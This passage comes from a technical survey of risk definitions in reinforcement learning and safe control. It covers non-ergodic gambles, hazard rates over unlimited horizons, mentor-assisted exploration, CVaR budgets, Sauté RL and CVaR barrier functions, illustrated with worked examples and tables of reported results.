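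After 100 rounds, the average across players is about $13,150, but the median is 52 cents and only 14% of players are ahead. More than half of that average comes from players who tossed at least 71 heads, which happens about once in 62,000 games. The theorems about finite chains do not apply, because wealth can take infinitely many values and its distribution never settles.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train an agent to choose what share of its wealth to stake. In 100 test games of 1,000 rounds, its median final wealth was $0.00025. But across a million games, the same policy's average final wealth was about $48,000, so it did well by the measure that training was meant to maximise.

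They then trained an agent on the growth in the logarithm of its wealth, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. The best stake by this measure is 25%, at which wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. This agent's median final wealth was $5,645. Under the risk-averse form of the exponential criterion, the agent staked nothing, so it avoided ruin but its wealth did not grow.

The average logarithm of final wealth depends only on how final wealth is distributed, so this remedy is itself outcome-based. The coin toss has no obvious error state, since a player's wealth never reaches zero. If the designer listed every level below $1 as an error state, a player who always stakes everything would enter one with a probability that approached 1 as the number of tosses grew.

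The ordinary average is a good guide when gains add up instead of multiplying, as *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains. A player who stakes $100 every time, and can cover a losing streak, gains $5 a round on average and has an 86% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. The average is also a good guide for people who pool their wealth. If 10,000 players did this after every round, the pool would grow by close to 5% each time.

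### Risk measures for agents that never stop learning

A measure of the total return needs an end point, which an agent that runs indefinitely does not have. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) proposes that such an agent must be able to assess its risk from a finite memory, and that new observations and changes in its attitude to risk must keep influencing what it does.

They argue that the usual measures fail because a measure of the return up to a fixed date ignores everything afterwards, and a measure with no end date would need unlimited memory. They also reject nested measures, because time consistency prevents the agent from changing its mind about which of two prospects is riskier. This second argument seems too strong, since a time-consistent agent can still revise its assessment of each prospect, and act differently, as it learns more about its situation.

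Their alternative, an *ergodic risk measure*, uses only a recent window of observations and gives up strict time consistency. An example is the long-run CVaR of the reward per step. They tested it on an agent that could stay in a "blue world" with a higher average reward or a "red world" with a better CVaR. The agent first learned to stay in the blue world, then moved to the red one as its risk setting changed from risk-neutral to risk-averse. In a second test, the rewards changed over time, and the agent kept finding the world with the better CVaR.

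The agent could move freely between the two worlds. To find the best policy, Rojas and Lee assume that some policy can get from every state to every other, which rules out fatal states. This matters because a robot that learns only from its own recent trips can never have its own destruction in its record. If the delivery robot is still working after 100 trips on the direct route, all 100 must have earned 90 points, so the CVaR in its window is also 90.

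### State-based risk over an unlimited horizon

The *hazard* is the chance that the agent enters a bad state at the next step, given that it has not entered one yet. With a constant hazard h, the chance of entering a bad state within n steps is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For any h above zero, however small, this chance approaches 1 as n grows.

| Hazard per step | Risk within 100 steps | Risk within 10,000 steps | Risk with no time limit | Average steps until entry |
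|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Over an unlimited horizon, any risk limit below 100% would reject all three policies, and the risk alone could not rank them. The average time until entry can still rank them, and engineers use this measure for walking robots that are bound to fall eventually on rough ground.

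Physical systems whose disturbances have no upper bound also leave any bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite horizon, as *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes. The paper therefore limits the probability of leaving within K steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) limits the same probability for systems with normally distributed noise.

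A policy can have a lifetime risk below 1 if its hazard falls fast enough. If the hazards at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never entering a bad state. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the hazard also falls towards zero, but the agent eventually enters a bad state with probability 1.

Exposure also grows with the number of people who use a system. If a language model responds dangerously to one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a million queries will almost certainly trigger it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from small tests. They measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test, and extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce it.

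### What discounting hides

Discounting can change which route is better for the delivery robot. If its owner multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each trip of delay, the direct route is worth 817 points over an unlimited life and the safe route 800. The safe route is better only if the factor is above about 0.92.

Geibel and Wysotzki also considered discounting the risk, because their learning algorithm might otherwise keep switching between policies. With a constant hazard h and a discount factor γ, the discounted risk is

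γh / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With a 1% chance of error at each step (h = 0.01) and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted probability of entering an error state is about 0.50, although the agent is certain to enter one eventually. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to adding a 1% chance at each step that the run ends harmlessly, so 0.50 is the probability that the error comes first. This is a sensible estimate for an agent that will be shut down after about 100 steps on average, but not for one that will keep running.

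Discounted risk is never higher than true risk, so a policy can keep its discounted risk within a limit while its true risk exceeds it. A hazard of 0.11% per step gives a discounted risk of about 10%, but the agent enters an error state within 1,000 steps in about two runs out of three. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the true risk against the limit. In their grid world, this led to the same policy as before.

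### Whether the hazard is constant

The evidence is unsettled on how an AI agent's hazard of failure changes during a long task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard explained results on a set of software and research tasks reasonably well. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026), following a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, concluded that the hazard probably falls during a task.

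*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next step, falls during a task. Suppose the hazard is always 10% per step on half of all tasks and 1% on the other half. The agent soon fails most of the harder tasks, so the average hazard among the tasks it has not yet failed drops from 5.5% to about 2.2% after 20 steps, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

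Zhao also tested two language models on tasks that shared their first steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared steps. Longer inputs appeared to be the largest cause. An agent's hazard on short tasks may therefore understate its hazard at the start of a long one. These are failures to complete a task, which need not be harmful or permanent, but any estimate of long-run risk from short runs has the same problem.

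### Agents that try everything

A learning agent can also create its own repeated exposure by exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. An agent can meet this definition even after a disaster, because an agent stuck in a trap is optimal if nothing it could do would help.

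Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal rewards for ever. Under that assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction with more than some fixed probability.

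The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 1,000 attempts. In another possible environment, everything up to that point would look the same, but the next attempt would bring maximal rewards for ever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. If each attempt at some course of action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

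This is the strong version of the theorem, for agents whose performance itself converges to the best possible, and a similar theorem covers agents that converge only on average. Neither theorem gives a time by which the agent will be destroyed or applies to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. "Incapacitated" also covers some welcome outcomes, such as someone fencing off the only cliff.

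The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent may decide further exploration is not worth the risk if it weighs all possible environments by their probability. They propose another agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. This approach is safe only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid the disaster.

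In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) account for repeated exposure by having the agent maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. As the horizon grows, the share of rounds in which this algorithm asks for help tends to zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

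This standard is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which normally accepts mistakes if they become rare enough for the average loss per step to tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that here the total loss over the whole run must tend to zero as the horizon lengthens. Suppose an agent's hazard per step exceeds the mentor's by 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the extra hazard is only 1% per step, but the agent has almost no chance of surviving them all.

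## Expressing one definition in the other, and using both

The two definitions differ only in notation if a designer can write each in terms of the other. A designer can largely do this, but has to supply some information in each direction.

### Scoring runs by the states they enter

To turn state-based risk into outcome-based risk, the designer gives each run a score of 1 if it enters an error state and 0 if it does not. The average score is then the probability of error, q, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's proof. If q is at most α, the worst share α of runs includes every error. If q is larger, those runs are all errors. Therefore

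CVaR of the score = min(q/α, 1)

The VaR of the score is 0 if q is at most α, and 1 otherwise. Requiring a VaR of 0 is therefore a chance constraint that caps the probability of error at α.

The table applies this to the four invented policies compared earlier. A and C harm nothing, B always breaks something irreplaceable, and D enters a fatal state in 1% of runs.

| Policy | Chance of error | CVaR of the score, worst 5% | VaR of the score, 5% | Variance of the score |
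|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| B | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B is the safest when CVaR is applied to the return and the riskiest when it is applied to the score. The earlier disagreement therefore came from the choice of which number to measure, and law invariance causes no problem once that number records the event. Variance still fails, because it is zero for a score that is always 1.

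For an event scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, CVaR gives no information beyond the event's probability. Limiting CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes to 0.2 is the same as limiting the probability to 1%, and this CVaR is 1 whether the probability is 6% or 60%.

CVaR becomes more useful if the score counts the steps spent in bad states. The two policies compared earlier both average one bad step per episode, but one has a single bad step in every episode and the other has 100 in one episode out of 100. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the first averages 1 bad step and the second averages 20. Chapman and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a non-negative score is at most its mean divided by the share of episodes considered. Here that limit is 1/0.05 = 20, so the second policy has the highest CVaR possible for its mean.

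Side-effect penalties are harder to translate, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. A record of the run does not show this, so the designer also needs a model of the environment.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The opposite translation adds the cost so far, or the remaining budget, to the description of the state. Going over budget then means entering a region of states that the designer can list as an error.

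Suppose a robot has to cross three corridors with a total cost of at most 3. Going fast earns 3 points and costs either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Going slowly earns 1 point and costs nothing. If the robot must never exceed its budget, working backwards from the last corridor gives the best action in each state.

| Corridors left | Budget left | Best action | Expected points from here |
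|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Fast | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | Slow | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Fast | 3 + (3 + 1)/2 = 5 |
| 2 | 1 | Slow | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Fast | 3 + (5 + 2)/2 = 6.5 |

A robot that doesn't track its budget can safely go fast only once, because two fast crossings might use 4 units of it, so the robot earns 5 points instead of 6.5. Going fast every time would earn 9 points but exceed the budget in half the runs.

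The same device works for the CVaR of a total cost. Once the designer fixes the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the only thing left to minimise is the average amount by which the total exceeds it. An agent that knows its running total can do this with ordinary methods, and the designer can then search for the best threshold. Chapman and colleagues credit this approach to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), and note that the extra state may have a large range, which makes the calculation harder.

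Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned the idea into a wrapper that works with almost any learning algorithm. The remaining budget z starts at the full budget d, and after each step it becomes

z′ = (z − cost)/γ

Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. With a budget of 3, a cost of 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent has 1/0.9, or about 1.11, left for the next step, when each unit of cost counts for only 0.9. If the remaining budget z falls below zero, the agent incurs an infinite cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it is also the best of the policies that stay within budget with probability 1.

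The experiments used a large finite cost, which only approximates that guarantee. In a task where the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms stayed within budget in every test run when they used the wrapper, but versions that limited the average cost did not. In a double-pendulum task, the average limit let agents exceed the budget from some starting positions and offset this by staying under it from others.

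Removing the budget from the state in the double-pendulum task made the agent use less of the budget than allowed and perform worse, much like the robot that can go fast only once. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with the full method. Tetteh and Fleming later had less success with a budget in the state. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training and that each further constraint adds a dimension to the state.

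### A fine for entering bad states

Sauté RL penalizes the agent by a finite amount for entering a bad region. If a large enough penalty would keep the agent out of error states, why would a designer need a separate notion of state-based risk?

Formally, the two approaches are close. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises a weighted sum, which one can rewrite as

ξ × expected return − risk = ξ × (expected return − risk/ξ)

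Multiplying by ξ does not change which policy is best, so the weight is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The weight of 0.64 in their grid world corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The equivalence holds only if the return and the risk are discounted at the same rate. If only the return is discounted, a late error counts in full towards the risk, but the penalty for it shrinks.

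One of the two reasons Geibel and Wysotzki give for not relying on a penalty is that the designer does not know what probability of error a given penalty will produce.

| Route | Expected points | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5% |
| Middle | 7 | 3% |
| Slow | 5 | 0% |

The robot takes the fast route, with a 5% chance of error, when the fine is 99, but switches to the slow route, with no chance of error, when the fine is 101. A designer who wants a risk of at most 4% cannot tell from the size of the fine whether the robot will keep the risk within that limit. If every reward were ten times as large, the robot would switch routes at a fine of 1,000.

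The designer can measure the resulting risk and adjust the fine, as Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm essentially does. But no fine makes the robot choose the middle route, which is the best single route with a risk of at most 4%. Their algorithm would miss it too, because it also searches by changing a weight. A robot that chose at random, taking the fast route four times in five and the slow route otherwise, would average 9 points, more than on the middle route, with a risk of exactly 4%. Geibel and Wysotzki exclude such policies for efficiency and predictability.

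Their other reason is moral, since a fine for an explosion in their chemical plant example would put a price on deaths. With a limit on risk, the owner doesn't have to state that price but still makes the trade-off. An owner who allows a 5% risk and therefore sends the robot by the fast route accepts that risk for 5 extra points, in effect treating an error as a loss of at most 100 points.

A limit can also be too permissive. If the fast route earned only 0.1 points more than the slow one, an owner who maximised points within the 5% limit would still choose the fast route. Even a fine of 3 for each error would prevent this. A designer can therefore use both a limit, to cap the probability of an error, and a fine, to deter risks taken for small gains.

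### Risk as a function of occupancy

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, proposed a third definition that draws on both of the others. They define risk, which they call *caution*, on a policy's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The agent maximises

expected return − c × ρ(occupancy)

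where ρ is the chosen risk function and c is its weight.

The function ρ can be based on states or rewards. To keep the agent in a safe set more than 95% of the time, ρ can be −log(share of time in the set − 0.95), which grows without limit as the share falls towards 95%. If there are several danger areas, ρ can be the largest share of time the agent spends in any one of them, so an agent that spends 3% of its time in one area and 1% in another has a risk of 3%. For rewards, ρ can be the variance of the reward per step.

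The main advantage is that the problem is convex for many of these functions, so an algorithm that keeps improving the occupancy will not get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The designer can then compute the policy from the occupancy, since the probability of an action in a state is the share of visits to that state in which the agent takes that action. Zhang and colleagues also avoid the time inconsistency of measures such as CVaR. The variance of the reward per step is not convex, so it needs a different algorithm.

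Zhang and colleagues describe caution as measuring the whole path of states, but their examples average over all paths, which hides differences between individual runs. For instance, two policies that each average one bad step per episode have the same risk by this measure.

The variance per step has a similar problem. Suppose one agent tosses a coin before each of ten steps to decide whether it earns 2 or 0, and another tosses once and keeps the result for all ten. The reward per step has a variance of 1 for both agents, but the total reward has a variance of 10 for the first agent and 100 for the second, which earns either 20 or 0 in total.

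### CVaR training followed by a check on actions

Some designers use outcome-based risk during training and then check the trained agent state by state. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle added 1 to the run's cost, and coming within 0.4 metres counted as a collision and ended the run. The training method, VIA, limits the average total cost of the worst 10% of runs (the CVaR) and includes a cost budget in the state.

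After training, they assumed that each of the policy network's inputs might be off by up to 0.01. For every state in the recorded runs, they calculated bounds on the speeds and turns the network could choose with such errors. They took nine combinations of speed and turn within those bounds and simulated the robot's movement under each until its next decision. They counted a state as safe if none of the nine led to a collision.

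| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

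RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower safety rate than VIA. He and colleagues conclude that the check finds risks that the average cost does not reflect. But the cost comparison is weak, because both figures have standard deviations of about 1.5. Limiting CVaR does not by itself explain VIA's success, since the other two methods that limit CVaR did worse than RCPO on every measure in the table.

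The safety rate is also a poor guide to collisions. TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. When He and colleagues ran VIA on a physical robot for 500 trials, its safety rate was 99.2%, about the same as in simulation, but its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%.

One reason is that the check bounds the robot's actions under sensor error one state at a time, not over whole trajectories. He and colleagues call it "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". Their computing times imply about 90 states per run, so even a rate of 99.1% leaves nearly one unsafe state per run on average. The method also needs a very small network, because the bounds become looser and slower to compute as the network grows.

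### CVaR barrier functions

Another combination puts CVaR inside a safety filter. With an ordinary barrier function B, the filter allows an action only if B keeps at least a chosen fraction of its value at the next step. Random disturbances make that next value uncertain, so Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, apply the test to the average of B over the worst share of cases.

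For example, suppose B is 10 and must be at least 5 after the next step. An action leaves B at 8 with 90% probability and at −2 with 10% probability. The action meets the requirement if it applies to the mean of B, which is 7, but not if it applies to the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, which is 3.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, with an obstacle one metre ahead. With the share set to 99.9%, almost the same as using the mean, the robot stopped at the obstacle but overstepped the limit. At 10%, it kept clear. They also prove that an agent that always passes the test keeps the nested CVaR of B at zero or above at every future step. This makes the assessments time-consistent but does not directly give the owner a probability of collision over the whole walk.

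Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, used a similar filter on a full-scale autonomous vehicle, which avoided a moving obstacle. They also ran 100 simulations at each of three levels of sensor error, counting a run as a success if the vehicle kept the required distance throughout.

| Sensor error | Plain barrier function | Better sensor fusion | Better fusion and CVaR |
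|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Noisy GPS | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| Noisy GPS and biased radio data | 92% | 90% | 100% |

CVaR helped most when only the GPS was noisy. The plain filter did better when the radio data were also biased, so CVaR's advantage depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Chang and colleagues also note that the filter may reject every action if the vehicle is already very close to an obstacle. They left out such cases, although a driver most needs the filter when an obstacle appears suddenly.

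A CVaR test at each step also bounds the probability of a violation at that step. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) applies CVaR over the worst 5% of cases to keep off-road vehicles from skidding. The resulting bound is about 2% per step because, with normally distributed errors, the worst 5% of cases average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and only about 2% of cases fall below that point. No vehicle broke the safety limits in the paper's simulations.

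But for a vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second, an independent 2% chance of a violation at each step would add up to a 33% chance of at least one violation within a second.

### Safe sets based on the worst moment of a run

Risk-sensitive reachability applies CVaR to the whole run instead. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* introduced the *risk-sensitive safe set*, the set of starting states from which some policy can keep the CVaR of the run's largest violation at or below a chosen level.

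The probability of ever leaving the permitted region is a special case of this definition. Chapman and colleagues show that it results from scoring each state 1 if it is outside the region and 0 if it is inside, then averaging over all runs instead of the worst ones. Scoring states by actual distance and averaging over only the worst runs also takes severity into account.

Risk measured over a whole run can be very different from risk measured at each step. Suppose a system runs for ten steps, and at each step a different 1% of runs exceed the limit by 10 units. At any one step, the excess averages 2 units over the worst 5% of runs. But 10% of runs exceed the limit at some point, so the largest excess in a run averages 10 units over the worst 5% of runs.

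This CVaR is difficult to calculate exactly. A designer could add the largest violation so far to the state, but that would make the problem bigger, so Chapman and colleagues derive an upper limit instead:

CVaR of the largest violation ≤ (1/k) · ln( (1/α) · E[ Σ exp(k · gₜ) ] )

In this formula, gₜ is the violation at step t, α is the share of worst runs, and k is a setting of at least 1. The expression inside the logarithm contains only the average of a sum over steps, so ordinary methods can minimise it. For each k, the designer needs to solve the problem only once and can use the result for any α.

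The gap between the limit and the true value depends on k. If a thermostat checks the temperature twice per run, and in 10% of runs the temperature is 0.1 °C too high at one of the checks, the true CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 0.1 °C. The formula gives 3.7 °C with k = 1, 0.38 °C with k = 10 and 0.11 °C with k = 100. But when violations are large, a large k can produce numbers too big for a computer's standard number format. For example, an excess of 14 °C with k = 100 requires calculating e¹⁴⁰⁰.

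The formula never understates the CVaR, so a designer who relies on it may reject some acceptable starting states but will not accept an unacceptable one, as long as the model's probabilities are correct.
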